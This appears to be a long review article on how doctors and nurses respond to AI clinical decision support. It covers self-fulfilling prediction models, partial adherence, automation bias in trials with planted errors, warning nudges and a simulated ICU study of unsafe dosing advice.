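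Adherence-aware advice may withhold the best plan from a doctor who would have followed it completely, because the designer expected less adherence. One alternative is to tell the doctor which recommendations belong together. In *Strategically Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, Hüyük and Doshi-Velez (2025) give an example in which current practice yields a reward of 2 and two recommended changes together yield 3, but making only the first change yields 1.5. They detect such links by forbidding the later action and recalculating the plan. If the earlier action disappears from the new plan, it served only to prepare for the later one, and the software should present the two together. In their experiments, recommendations that accounted for these links led to greater improvements, both on average and in the worst cases.

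For the hypothetical patient described earlier, whose doctor added drug B without stopping drug A, this would mean presenting the switch from A to B as a single recommendation. The doctor could still refuse it, but would know that starting B makes sense only if they also stop A.

Another way to prevent harmful mixtures is to limit when or how the doctor can depart from the algorithm. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* proposes a rule under which the human makes the decisions until a calculated moment and the algorithm makes them afterwards. The rule is guaranteed to outperform the human, but after that moment the algorithm replaces the doctor's decisions instead of supporting them. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), the AI removes some options and lets the person choose among the rest. Players of a firefighting game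 who used this system scored about 30% higher than players without it and 2% higher than the AI alone. The experiment did not involve treating patients, and a doctor may need an option that the AI has removed.

### Predictions that make themselves come true

An accurate risk score can do harm if a hospital draws the wrong conclusion from it, even though the score doesn't recommend a plan that a doctor could follow only in part. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' main example, a hospital wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects, so it reserves the treatment for those likely to live longest. A model predicts from the tumour's growth rate whether a patient will survive six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse predictions, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy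 than slow-growing ones, so the patients who lose the treatment are those who would benefit most from it.

The invented numbers below show what happens to 1,000 patients, half with each type of tumour. Radiotherapy does not affect the survival of patients with slow-growing tumours.

| | Slow-growing: survivors out of 500 | Fast-growing: survivors out of 500 | Overall survival | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
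| Everyone gets radiotherapy | 300 (60%) | 200 (40%) | 50% | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing tumours get it | 300 (60%) | 100 (20%) | 40% | 0.71 |

Under the new policy, 100 more patients die, yet the model now ranks patients better. When a model makes only two different predictions, its AUC is the average of the share of survivors given the better prediction and the share of non-survivors given the worse one. Before the change, both shares were 60%. Afterwards, 300 of the 400 survivors had slow-growing tumours (75%), and 400 of the 600 patients who died had fast-growing ones (67%). Withdrawing treatment widened the survival gap between the two tumour types, so tumour type now predicts survival better.

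Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful if using it to decide treatment leaves some group of patients with worse outcomes than under the old policy. They call it self-fulfilling if its AUC is at least as high after the hospital starts using it as before. Their proof covers one treatment, an outcome that either happens or doesn't, and two groups of patients. The hospital used to treat everyone or no one. It now treats only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, which one group exceeds and the other doesn't. The mix of patients stays the same.

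In this setting, they prove that a model is self-fulfilling whenever the treatment never makes the predicted outcome less likely. A model is harmful exactly when the hospital takes a treatment away from a group it helps or gives it to a group it hurts. The radiotherapy model meets both conditions. Neither condition depends on how well the model performed on old records, so an excellent result in a component-level check does not rule out harm.

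Whether a change in AUC is good or bad news depends on who got the treatment before and how the hospital uses the predictions:

| Who gets treatment now | Who got it before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
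| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The last row describes many warning systems. If an alarm prompts effective treatment for high-risk patients who would not otherwise have got it, fewer of them have the outcome that the alarm predicted. Their outcomes become more like those of low-risk patients, and the AUC falls. A hospital that judged the alarm by its AUC might therefore switch off an alarm that was helping patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this could be one explanation for disappointing results such as those of the Epic Sepsis Model, although that model may just have performed poorly in new hospitals. They offer their table for checking whether a model introduced without proper testing has done harm, and don't recommend it for evaluating new models.

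### What calibration can reveal

A calibration check would have revealed the problem in the radiotherapy example. The model correctly predicted 60% and 40% survival while everyone got treatment. It still predicts 40% for patients with fast-growing tumours, but now only 20% of them survive.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a model's predictions match the survival rate in each group both before and after a hospital starts using it, the survival rates can't have changed. For each group, the hospital either kept the same treatment or changed it without affecting survival. The proof requires each group to have its own prediction, because if several groups shared one, a gain in one group could hide a loss in another.

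A model that stays calibrated can still be useful for treatment decisions if the treatment has side effects, so van Amsterdam and colleagues go too far in concluding that such a model is useless. If the hospital had used the same model to give radiotherapy only to patients with fast-growing tumours, overall survival would have stayed at 50%, and the model's calibration and AUC would not have changed. But 500 patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that wasn't helping them.

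A loss of calibration is also hard to interpret in practice. In the example, harm from the new policy accounts for the entire gap between the predicted 40% and the observed 20%. A real hospital could have the same gap because it had begun admitting sicker patients or had changed some other part of their care.

Updating the model with recent data, a common response to such a gap, would hide the problem here. The updated model would predict 60% and 20%, matching what happens to patients under the new policy. Its AUC would be 0.71, and the hospital would have no reason to start treating fast-growing tumours again. The ethicists King and Mertens argue that self-fulfilling prophecies turn into feedback loops because failures of accountability lead to a failure to make corrections.

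Good calibration overall can also hide errors in smaller groups. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) describes a population in which using a calibrated model is better on average than treating everyone or treating no one. But using the model is worse than treating no one among men, and worse than treating everyone among women.

In an invented example, treatment is worthwhile for anyone whose risk is above 20%, and a model gives each patient a risk of either 30% or 15%. Half of the patients at each level are men. Among patients with a predicted risk of 30%, the true risk is 10% for men and 50% for women. Among those with a predicted risk of 15%, it is 5% for men and 25% for women. Both predictions are correct on average, but doctors who follow the model would treat men whose risk is only 10% and leave women with a 25% risk untreated. A doctor who used to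 treat all the women and none of the men would make worse decisions for both sexes by following it.

### Whether doctors would act this way

Some of the assumptions behind the radiotherapy example are realistic. Doctors already use prognosis to decide who should get less treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. Scarcity can also lead doctors to give less treatment to patients with poor predictions. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms*, a collection of comments from outside experts, the surgeon Ewen Harrison imagines a tool that predicts recovery after knee replacement. Doctors plan to use it to find out who would benefit from intensive rehabilitation, but because places are limited, they give them to the patients with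 the best predictions. The others get less physiotherapy and recover slowly, which seems to confirm the tool's predictions.

The harm can also occur when treatment effects and differences between groups are moderate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated a range of such values, and harmful self-fulfilling models appeared in many of the simulations. In some of these, the AUC rose by more than 0.1. Such models also appeared in some cases where the treatment helped one group and hurt the other, which their proof doesn't cover.

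Other assumptions are less realistic. Few hospitals have treated everyone or no one, and most models use many features of a patient instead of one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave these cases to future work. Ian Simpson, a professor of biomedical informatics at the University of Edinburgh, said in 2025 that such models were not yet widely used in Britain's National Health Service. He also thought the problem was less serious for diagnostic tools, because doctors would probably still choose treatment in the usual way after the diagnosis.

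The model's most important simplification may be that doctors apply the threshold mechanically. A good cancer specialist would know that fast-growing tumours respond to radiotherapy and might object to the policy. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist and another of the outside experts, concluded for this reason that human oversight is necessary.

But *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) shows that careful reasoning may not be enough. It describes a doctor whose model predicts that a cancer patient has two months to live. If the model learned from patients who had little treatment, intensive treatment might extend this patient's life. If it learned from patients who had the most intensive treatment available, the prediction suggests that such treatment would only cause suffering. The right decision therefore depends on which kind of patients the model learned from, and the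 doctor often doesn't know this.

Nyberg and colleagues then simulated a perfectly rational doctor who used the prediction to revise their beliefs about how well the treatment works. The doctor chose between two doses using a model trained on 1,000 past patients. The model had the right mathematical form for the data but ignored which treatment each patient had. In some settings, the prediction improved the doctor's estimates and the patients' outcomes. In others, a single mistaken belief was enough to make the outcomes worse than with no model.

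This result also comes from a simulation, and real doctors don't update their beliefs so precisely. But it suggests that telling doctors how the patients in the training data were treated would be an inexpensive precaution. Developers should already publish this information under reporting guidelines that Nyberg and colleagues cite, but doctors also need to see it at the bedside.

### Evaluations that would catch the harm

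Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster randomised trial the best test. Researchers randomly choose which clinicians get the model, then compare patient outcomes between the two groups. In the radiotherapy example, such a trial would compare 40% survival with 50%, regardless of the rise in AUC. Comparing outcomes before and after a hospital introduces a model is easier but less reliable, because other treatments and practices may change at the same time.

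A trial would also reveal the harm from partial adherence, but only at the adherence level of the clinicians who took part. In the five-state example, if the trial's doctors followed 95% of the corrected plan's recommendations, the plan would return about 0.52 and look better than usual practice. In a hospital where doctors followed 80%, it would return 0.46 and do harm. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet therefore urge developers to check a tool's performance across a range of adherence levels before anyone uses it.

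Developers can also avoid the radiotherapy mistake by building a model that predicts each patient's outcome both with and without treatment. For slow-growing tumours, it would predict 60% survival either way. For fast-growing ones, it would predict 40% with radiotherapy and 20% without, so clinicians could see who needs the treatment. Such a model has to learn from large randomised trials or from records that include every important reason why some patients got the treatment and others didn't. A hospital that has always treated everyone can't build one from its own records, because they contain no untreated patients.

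## Experiments that plant errors in the AI's advice

Good tools rarely fail, so many researchers who study how clinicians respond to wrong advice insert the errors deliberately. They then know exactly which advice is wrong and can show every participant the same errors. Lyell and colleagues used this method in their prescribing experiment with medical students, described earlier.

Two studies from 2023 planted errors in AI diagnostic advice. Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, according to The Hospitalist. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above baseline with a standard AI model and its explanations but fell 11.3 points below baseline with a deliberately biased model. *Automation Bias in Mammography*,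 by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, found that very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when a supposed AI made the right suggestion and 45.5% when it made a wrong one. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

### Doctors trained to question AI

Training might protect doctors from such mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in Lahore, Pakistan, tested doctors who had already completed a 20-hour course on what chatbots can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers.

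The trial ran from June to August 2025. Each of 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written patient cases. For each case, they could read a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, use ordinary medical references, or do both. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, got the chatbot's recommendations unmodified. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a registry entry for the trial, the errors were "subtle yet clinically significant", and a trained doctor should have been able to spot them.

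The main score measured reasoning as well as the final answer. Under the team's plan, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors would list three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, choose the most likely one, and propose up to three next steps. A partly correct answer would earn partial credit. Three doctors graded the answers without knowing which group each participant belonged to.

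| | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points | 8.3 to 19.7 |
| Accuracy of top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points | 10.0 to 26.6 |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw the same correct advice, so the effect of a planted error must have been larger than the table shows. If the two groups did equally well on those three cases, and all six cases were about equally hard, the doctors who saw planted errors scored about 62% on the three cases with errors, on both measures.

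*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, published in NEJM Clinician, reports that only about 70% of the participating doctors consulted ChatGPT, so some never saw the errors. Reasoning scores on the flawed cases fell by 23 points across the whole group. If the errors affected only the doctors who consulted ChatGPT, those doctors' scores fell by roughly 33 points.

The results show that doctors were still susceptible to the errors after 20 hours of training. Because every participant had taken the training, the results don't show whether it helped, and untrained doctors might have done worse.

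### The missing control groups

The trial doesn't isolate automation bias, because wrong information from any source can lower scores. A doctor who heard the same errors from a colleague might have done just as badly. To test for that bias, the trial would need a third group of doctors who got the same flawed recommendations but believed that a human expert had written them. Only a lower score in the ChatGPT group than in the third group would show that doctors are especially inclined to trust a machine.

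Gaube, Suresh and colleagues had already made this comparison for chest X-rays in *Do as AI say* (2021). They showed eight X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine. Every case came with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong for two of the eight. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

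Wrong advice lowered accuracy substantially, and the supposed source of the advice made no significant difference. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors gave the wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but they still followed it. Asking doctors how much they trust a tool may therefore reveal little about how they will use it.

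This supports the objection, at least for short written advice about X-rays. Gaube and colleagues did not test the longer, more fluent arguments that a chatbot can give for a wrong diagnosis. The label may matter in other circumstances. A later study, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, used the same materials but only correct advice. Doctors in that study were more accurate when they believed the advice came from an AI.

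The choice of remedy depends on whether the same mistake from a colleague would also have misled the doctor, although the patient is harmed either way. If doctors trust machines too much, teaching them about the weaknesses of AI might help. If they are easily swayed by any suggestion, having them write down their own diagnosis first might work better. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually ask a colleague for advice only after reviewing the case themselves, whereas software may offer its opinion before they have formed their own.

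Showing interaction harm requires a control group with no AI. The Lahore trial instead compared doctors who received advice with planted errors to doctors who received correct advice. ChatGPT's correct recommendations probably raised scores, so part of the 14-point gap between the groups could reflect that benefit rather than harm from the errors. If doctors without AI would have scored 60% on the flawed cases, the planted errors left doctors no worse off than having no chatbot.

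That is quite possible. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 doctors trained to use AI, those with a chatbot scored 71.4% and those without one scored 42.6%. Its cases may have been harder, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they are a reason not to treat the 14 points as a measure of harm. The 11.3-point fall that Jabbour and colleagues found is better evidence of interaction harm because they measured it against a baseline without AI.

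### Warning lights for doubtful advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to make doctors more careful in checking the recommendations that need it. The study gave 72 doctors with AI training six vignettes with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, a newer model. This time, both groups saw errors in three of the six recommendations, and one group also saw a two-part "nudge".

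The top of the advice panel showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind doctors that it makes mistakes. Below this, a percentage and a coloured light rated the recommendation for the current case. Three AI models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each gave a confidence rating, and the average determined the colour. According to the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

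Doctors who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This difference combines the nudge's effect when the advice was flawed with its effect when the advice was correct. A warning can help doctors catch errors, but it can also make them distrust good advice, and the overall score doesn't separate these two effects.

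The balance between these effects matters because real tools are wrong much less than half the time. If the nudge had no effect when the advice was correct, it must have raised scores by about 15 points when the advice was wrong. With a tool that was wrong in 5% of cases, the average gain would then be a little under 1 point. But the trial's result would be the same if the nudge lowered scores by 5 points when the advice was correct and raised them by 20 when it was wrong. With the same tool, the nudge would then lower doctors' average score by almost 4 points.

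The light may also work less well on real mistakes than on planted ones. When researchers insert an error into ChatGPT's advice, another AI model may easily detect that the diagnosis doesn't fit the case. If the mistake is ChatGPT-5.1's own, GPT-5.1 will probably accept the same wrong answer and give it a high rating. The other two models might catch the error, but they could also do poorly on the same cases. A fairer test would collect ChatGPT's own mistakes and count how many turned the light red.

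Doctors in the nudge group got both parts together, so the trial doesn't show whether they needed the accuracy figure. The coloured light was also close to a second opinion, so they may have scored higher because its ratings showed them which advice was wrong, rather than because the nudge made them think more carefully.

### Nurses judging patients at risk

A lot of hospital software estimates how likely a patient is to deteriorate, rather than suggesting a diagnosis. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested how such estimates affected 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, who each judged ten past intensive care patients. The researchers didn't need to invent errors, because the algorithm's predictions for these patients ranged from very accurate to very misleading.

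Participants always saw a chart with the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. They worked with four versions of the display:

- the chart alone
- the chart with a percentage showing the predicted chance that the patient would soon need emergency care
- the chart with annotations marking data relevant to the patient's condition
- the chart with both the percentage and the annotations

Participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. A good rating was high for a patient who was heading for an emergency and low for one who wasn't. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an article by the three researchers, reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

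These percentages express the change in participants' concern as a share of the gap between their ratings of emergency and non-emergency patients without AI. They aren't percentages of correct answers, so a fall can exceed 100%. In a hypothetical example, nurses without AI rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 4 for other patients, a gap of 3 points. If an accurate prediction raises their concern for an emergency patient from 7 to 8.8, the 1.8-point change is a 60% improvement.

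If a misleading prediction lowers their concern for that patient from 7 to 4, the loss is 100%, and they are no more worried about a patient in danger than they would normally be about a safe one. A loss of 120% would lower the rating to 3.4, below their normal rating for a safe patient.

Although the figure for misleading predictions is larger, whether the tool does more harm than good overall depends on how often it misleads. If every prediction were at one of the two extremes and all changes in concern mattered equally, the midpoint of each range implies that the tool would do net harm once about 36% of its predictions were misleading. But failing to notice an emergency is usually worse than worrying about a safe patient, so a tool that misses emergencies could do net harm at a much lower error rate.

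The algorithm did badly on some cases that nurses without AI found easy, and nurses who saw its misleading predictions misjudged those cases too. A hospital that tested the nurses and the algorithm separately might have expected the nurses to catch the algorithm's worst errors, because in the probability models described earlier, two judges with different weaknesses rarely make the same mistake.

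Morey and colleagues found no sign that participants were making less effort or deliberately leaving the decision to the AI. Follow-up analyses suggested that participants couldn't reliably tell when a prediction was wrong. If so, telling nurses to try harder would achieve little.

Most participants were undergraduates, and the 12 licensed nurses were too few to show how experienced nurses would react. The mammography study suggests that experience would reduce the effect but not remove it, since even its most experienced radiologists did much worse when the AI's suggestions were wrong.

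### Joint Activity Testing

Morey and colleagues present the nurse study as an example of Joint Activity Testing, a method that their laboratory at Ohio State University developed in 2020. Evaluators choose a range of difficult cases, including some on which the AI does well, some moderately well and some badly. People work on these cases with and without the AI. The evaluators then report how the AI changed people's performance at each level of AI accuracy, instead of giving one overall average.

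Two hypothetical warning tools show why this is useful. Each is accurate in 80% of cases, mediocre in 15% and badly wrong in 5%. With the first tool, nurses' scores rise by 10 points when it is accurate, stay the same when it is mediocre and fall by 20 points when it is badly wrong. With the second, the corresponding changes are a 12-point rise, no change and a 52-point fall. Both tools raise the average score by 7 points, but nurses do much worse with the second when it is badly wrong.

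The method also helps developers decide what to work on. If nurses recover well from the tool's worst errors, making those errors rarer may be enough. If they don't, a more accurate version could still be dangerous when it fails, and the developers may need to change how it presents its predictions. Morey and colleagues warn against simply fixing each failure that a test reveals, because no test will find every failure and a fix can introduce new ones.

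Their AI Frontiers article describes testing people and AI together as the only reliable way at present to predict a tool's effects in practice. The nurse study supports a weaker conclusion, that testing the algorithm and the nurses separately would have given the wrong impression. Its participants rated old cases on a screen, and nobody compared the results with what happened after a hospital introduced the tool.

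Joint Activity Testing is also slower and more expensive than running an algorithm on stored cases, but it doesn't always need hundreds of people. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), most of the laboratory's earlier projects had 20 to 30 participants.

### When explanations help

In the nurse study, adding annotations to explain the prediction made no significant difference, even when the marked data did not support the prediction. Explanations are supposed to help people recognise bad advice by showing them the reasons for it. Rayo told Ohio State University that the solid red bar used to show the prediction had "roundly overwhelmed" any effect of the annotations. Nurses could read the bar at a glance but had to work out what the marked data meant.

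Annotations without a prediction had an effect similar to that of the predictions, but weaker. They helped in some cases and misled in others, so participants seem to have treated them as more advice instead of using them to check the advice they already had. Explanations also failed to reduce the harm from biased models in Jabbour and colleagues' study.

A simple explanation can still help if it is easy to check. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study on finding lung cancer in chest X-rays, wrong AI results led radiologists to make wrong decisions. But when the AI drew a box around the suspicious area, radiologists did better whether the AI was right or wrong. The box shows them where to look, so they can judge the area for themselves.

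Wrong AI results also influenced radiologists less when the researchers told them that the AI's output would be deleted instead of kept in the patient's file. This fits McLaughlin and Spiess's idea that doctors follow a recommendation partly because they fear the consequences of wrongly overruling it. If the output is deleted, someone reviewing the case later can't blame the radiologist for ignoring it.

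Citations may make wrong answers more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. The researchers planted no errors, so any wrong answers from the assistant were its own. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

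In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and the assistant was wrong. Doctors who thought that none of the sources supported the assistant's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought that at least one source did kept theirs in only 8 of 23. Committing to their own answer before seeing the assistant's didn't prevent them from abandoning it.

The numbers are small, and the comparison doesn't prove that the citations changed the doctors' minds. Doctors who already found the assistant's answer convincing may have been more likely to think the sources supported it. Researchers could test the effect of citations by showing all the doctors the same wrong answers and including the citations for only a randomly chosen half.

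### Errors that occur naturally and rarely

The advice was wrong in half the cases in the 2026 nudge trial and in 12 of the last 40 cases in Dratsch and colleagues' study. A tool that was wrong this often would probably fail its component-level check, so the results can't show directly how clinicians would use a tool that is nearly always right.

Doctors who notice several mistakes in the AI's advice within an hour may check the rest more carefully, while doctors who go weeks without noticing one may stop checking. Experiments with frequent errors could therefore underestimate how often clinicians miss an error in practice. Dratsch and colleagues tried to build trust by starting with ten correct suggestions, but that is very different from months of reliable service.

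A planted error could do more harm than an error the AI makes on its own, because researchers can plant it in a case that most doctors would have got right alone. The AI's own errors are more likely to occur in difficult cases, which doctors might have got wrong anyway.

Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham avoided this problem by using the real mistakes of a commercial mammography tool, as AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes. Ten readers judged the same mammograms without the tool and then, six weeks later, with it. For the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. This is clear evidence of missed-error harm, because the same people had found many of these cancers unaided. Alberdi and colleagues found a similar gap two decades earlier, but they compared separate groups they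 hadn't assigned at random.

Eye-tracking showed that readers looked slightly less closely at the missed cancers when they had the tool, making 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47, with each lasting 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These differences seem too small to explain the large drop in detection, so readers probably also became more willing to dismiss what they saw. False prompts did less harm. Readers cleared 39% of the healthy cases the tool had wrongly marked, compared with 21% when they worked alone.

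Although the errors were real, Chen's team had chosen a set of cases in which the tool missed 14 of 40 cancers. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which errors were much rarer. Pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without an AI, which was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). In 93 of those 120, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one.

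The pathologists agreed with the AI's errors in 93 readings (77.5%), but they would probably have got most of these wrong anyway, because over all the assisted readings they did worse with the AI than without it in only 32. Only 12 of those 32 met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. The AI corrected 477 wrong diagnoses, about 15 for each reading in which accuracy was lost. Measuring only how often pathologists agreed with the AI's errors would have suggested severe automation bias and greatly exaggerated the harm.

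A low overall rate can also be misleading. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25%. They abandoned a correct first judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This could happen only when the pathologist was right and the AI was wrong, so the rate in those cases must have been higher. Pathologists replaced a wrong first judgement with correct AI advice in 29 assessments, so these changes of mind did slightly more harm than good. Time pressure did not make pathologists follow wrong advice more often, but it seemed to make their errors larger when they did.

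Most of these experiments also leave out parts of ordinary care that could help a clinician notice a mistake. In the 2026 nudge trial, for example, doctors read prepared recommendations and couldn't ask ChatGPT questions. A follow-up question might have exposed an error or produced a more persuasive defence of it. The patient in a vignette also can't get better or worse after treatment, and no nurse is there to question an odd dose. These omissions may partly explain why doctors caught more of the bad advice at a simulated bedside.

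## Unsafe advice in a simulated intensive care unit

Festor and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians at a simulated bedside would stop the kind of dangerous dose that the team had earlier counted in stored records. The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, many more than most experiments with written cases would suggest. But the unsafe doses were extreme and the physicians had good reason to be suspicious, so 83% is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast for a real hospital.

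### Six patients and a scripted nurse

All 38 physicians worked in intensive care or had within the past six months. Each entered a room with a patient mannequin they could examine, a monitor showing vital signs, a paper chart, a handover note and a large screen for the AI. A researcher played the bedside nurse and could give only scripted answers.

Each physician saw six patients with sepsis and went through the same steps for each one:

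1. They assessed the patient, chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, and stated whether they wanted help from a senior colleague. Physicians who were already senior could ask for a second opinion.
2. They saw the AI's recommended doses with four explanations, and rated how far they agreed.
3. They chose their doses again and stated again whether they wanted help.
4. They stated whether they would stop the AI's recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically.

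The 83% comes from the last step, which Festor and colleagues included because a physician may disagree with a dose without thinking it dangerous. But ordinary decision support doesn't work automatically in this way.

The researchers, not a real AI, wrote a safe and an unsafe recommendation for every patient. In a pilot, specialists agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels. Each physician received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, starting with a safe one to build some trust. Of the 228 recommendations given in total, 76 were unsafe. *Evaluating the Human Safety Net* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2023), an earlier report of the study, lists the doses. Fluid is in millilitres an hour, and the vasopressor, noradrenaline, is in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute.

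| Patient | Safe fluid | Safe vasopressor | Unsafe fluid | Unsafe vasopressor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 50 with pneumonia, early in treatment | 900 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Woman of 84 with a urinary infection | 70 | 0.09 | 5 | 0.75 |
| Woman of 42 with COVID-19 and a new fever | 50 | 0.04 | 100 | 0.54 |
| Man of 63 after surgery for a perforated bowel, already on 0.34 of vasopressor | 236 | 0.38 | 20 | 0 |
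| Woman of 33 with infected, leaking heart valves | 30 | 0.02 | 278 | 0.47 |
| Man of 29 with a suspected flesh-destroying infection, already on 0.14 of vasopressor | 0 | 0.19 | 377 | 0.02 |

### What the physicians stopped

Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the safe ones (21% to 37%). They let 13 unsafe recommendations through, but in seven of those cases they wanted senior help. Counting those seven as stopped raises the 83% to 92%, which the paper's abstract gives as the share of clinicians who rejected unsafe advice.

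Counting a request for help as a rejection is generous. Physicians wanted help in 40% of cases before they saw any advice, so some of the seven requests may have had nothing to do with the AI. Asking was also easy in the simulation, whereas a junior doctor on a night shift may hesitate to wake a consultant. Still, unsafe advice prompted more requests, with physicians wanting help in 57% of cases after unsafe advice and 36% after safe advice.

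Physicians who would have stopped the advice could still be influenced by it when choosing their own doses. They changed at least one dose in 105 of the 228 cases. Their fluid doses moved by an average of 80 mL an hour after safe advice and 40 mL an hour after unsafe advice. Their vasopressor doses moved by an average of 0.01 after safe advice and 0.08 after unsafe advice. A change of 0.08 is almost as large as the entire safe dose for the 84-year-old woman. Relative to the gap between the physician's first dose and the AI's, unsafe advice had about as much influence as safe advice. The physicians it influenced most tended to ask for help, so a senior colleague might have reversed some of these changes.

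The bedside setting doesn't seem to have weakened the influence of ordinary advice. In the group's earlier study with written cases, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, AI advice changed fluid doses by 90 mL an hour, although that study compared different doctors rather than the same doctor before and after seeing the advice.

Festor and colleagues measured whether physicians noticed unsafe advice. They did not count errors in the physicians' final doses, because nobody knows the best dose in sepsis. The results therefore don't show how often missed-error harm would have occurred. Measuring that would require counting the physicians who first chose a safe dose and then changed it to a dangerous one.

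### Junior doctors, senior doctors and the nurse

Junior physicians, with less than five years in intensive care, stopped 79% of unsafe recommendations, compared with 83% for senior physicians. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study was so small that it could have missed a gap of 15 or even 20 points. Juniors asked for a second opinion far more often, in 70% of cases compared with 28%. Juniors stopped or sought a second opinion on 94% of unsafe recommendations, and seniors 91%. Festor and colleagues suggest that junior doctors might need access to senior advice when they use some of these tools.

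After one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. If the physician had decided to stop the advice, the nurse pointed out that the AI had seen thousands more patients than the physician had. The nurse also asked why a hospital would have new technology and not use it, and what would happen if something went wrong and the family learned that staff had gone against the AI. If the physician had let the advice through, the nurse argued for stopping it.

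The physician's decision stayed the same in 36 of 38 cases (95%). The other two physicians, both junior, had decided to stop the unsafe advice and were persuaded to let it through. None of the physicians who had let unsafe advice through changed their minds, although there were probably only about six of them. The abstract describes the 5% as physicians who changed their dose, but the nurse's challenge concerned only whether to stop the AI.

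Two physicians out of 38 is too few to estimate the rate precisely, and it could be anywhere from under 1% to about 18%. The nurse also argued only about AI in general. A real nurse could mention details about the patient, such as how the blood pressure had responded to the last dose change, and might be more persuasive in either direction.

### Where the physicians looked

The 38 physicians wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for only 19 of them. Six of these 19 were senior, compared with just over half of the whole group. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports the full analysis. It followed a 2023 workshop abstract, *Eye-tracking of clinician behaviour with explainable AI decision support*.

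The researchers counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. Physicians made an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Physicians did not look more at the chart, monitor or mannequin after unsafe advice than after safe advice.

They also did not clearly look more at the explanations when the advice was unsafe. These explanations covered how much better the AI rated its dose than the alternatives, how the dose would change the risk of death, which measurements had mattered most and which past patients had most influenced the advice. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. This difference was not significant, but Nagendran and colleagues calculated that they had too few participants to detect a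 real difference.

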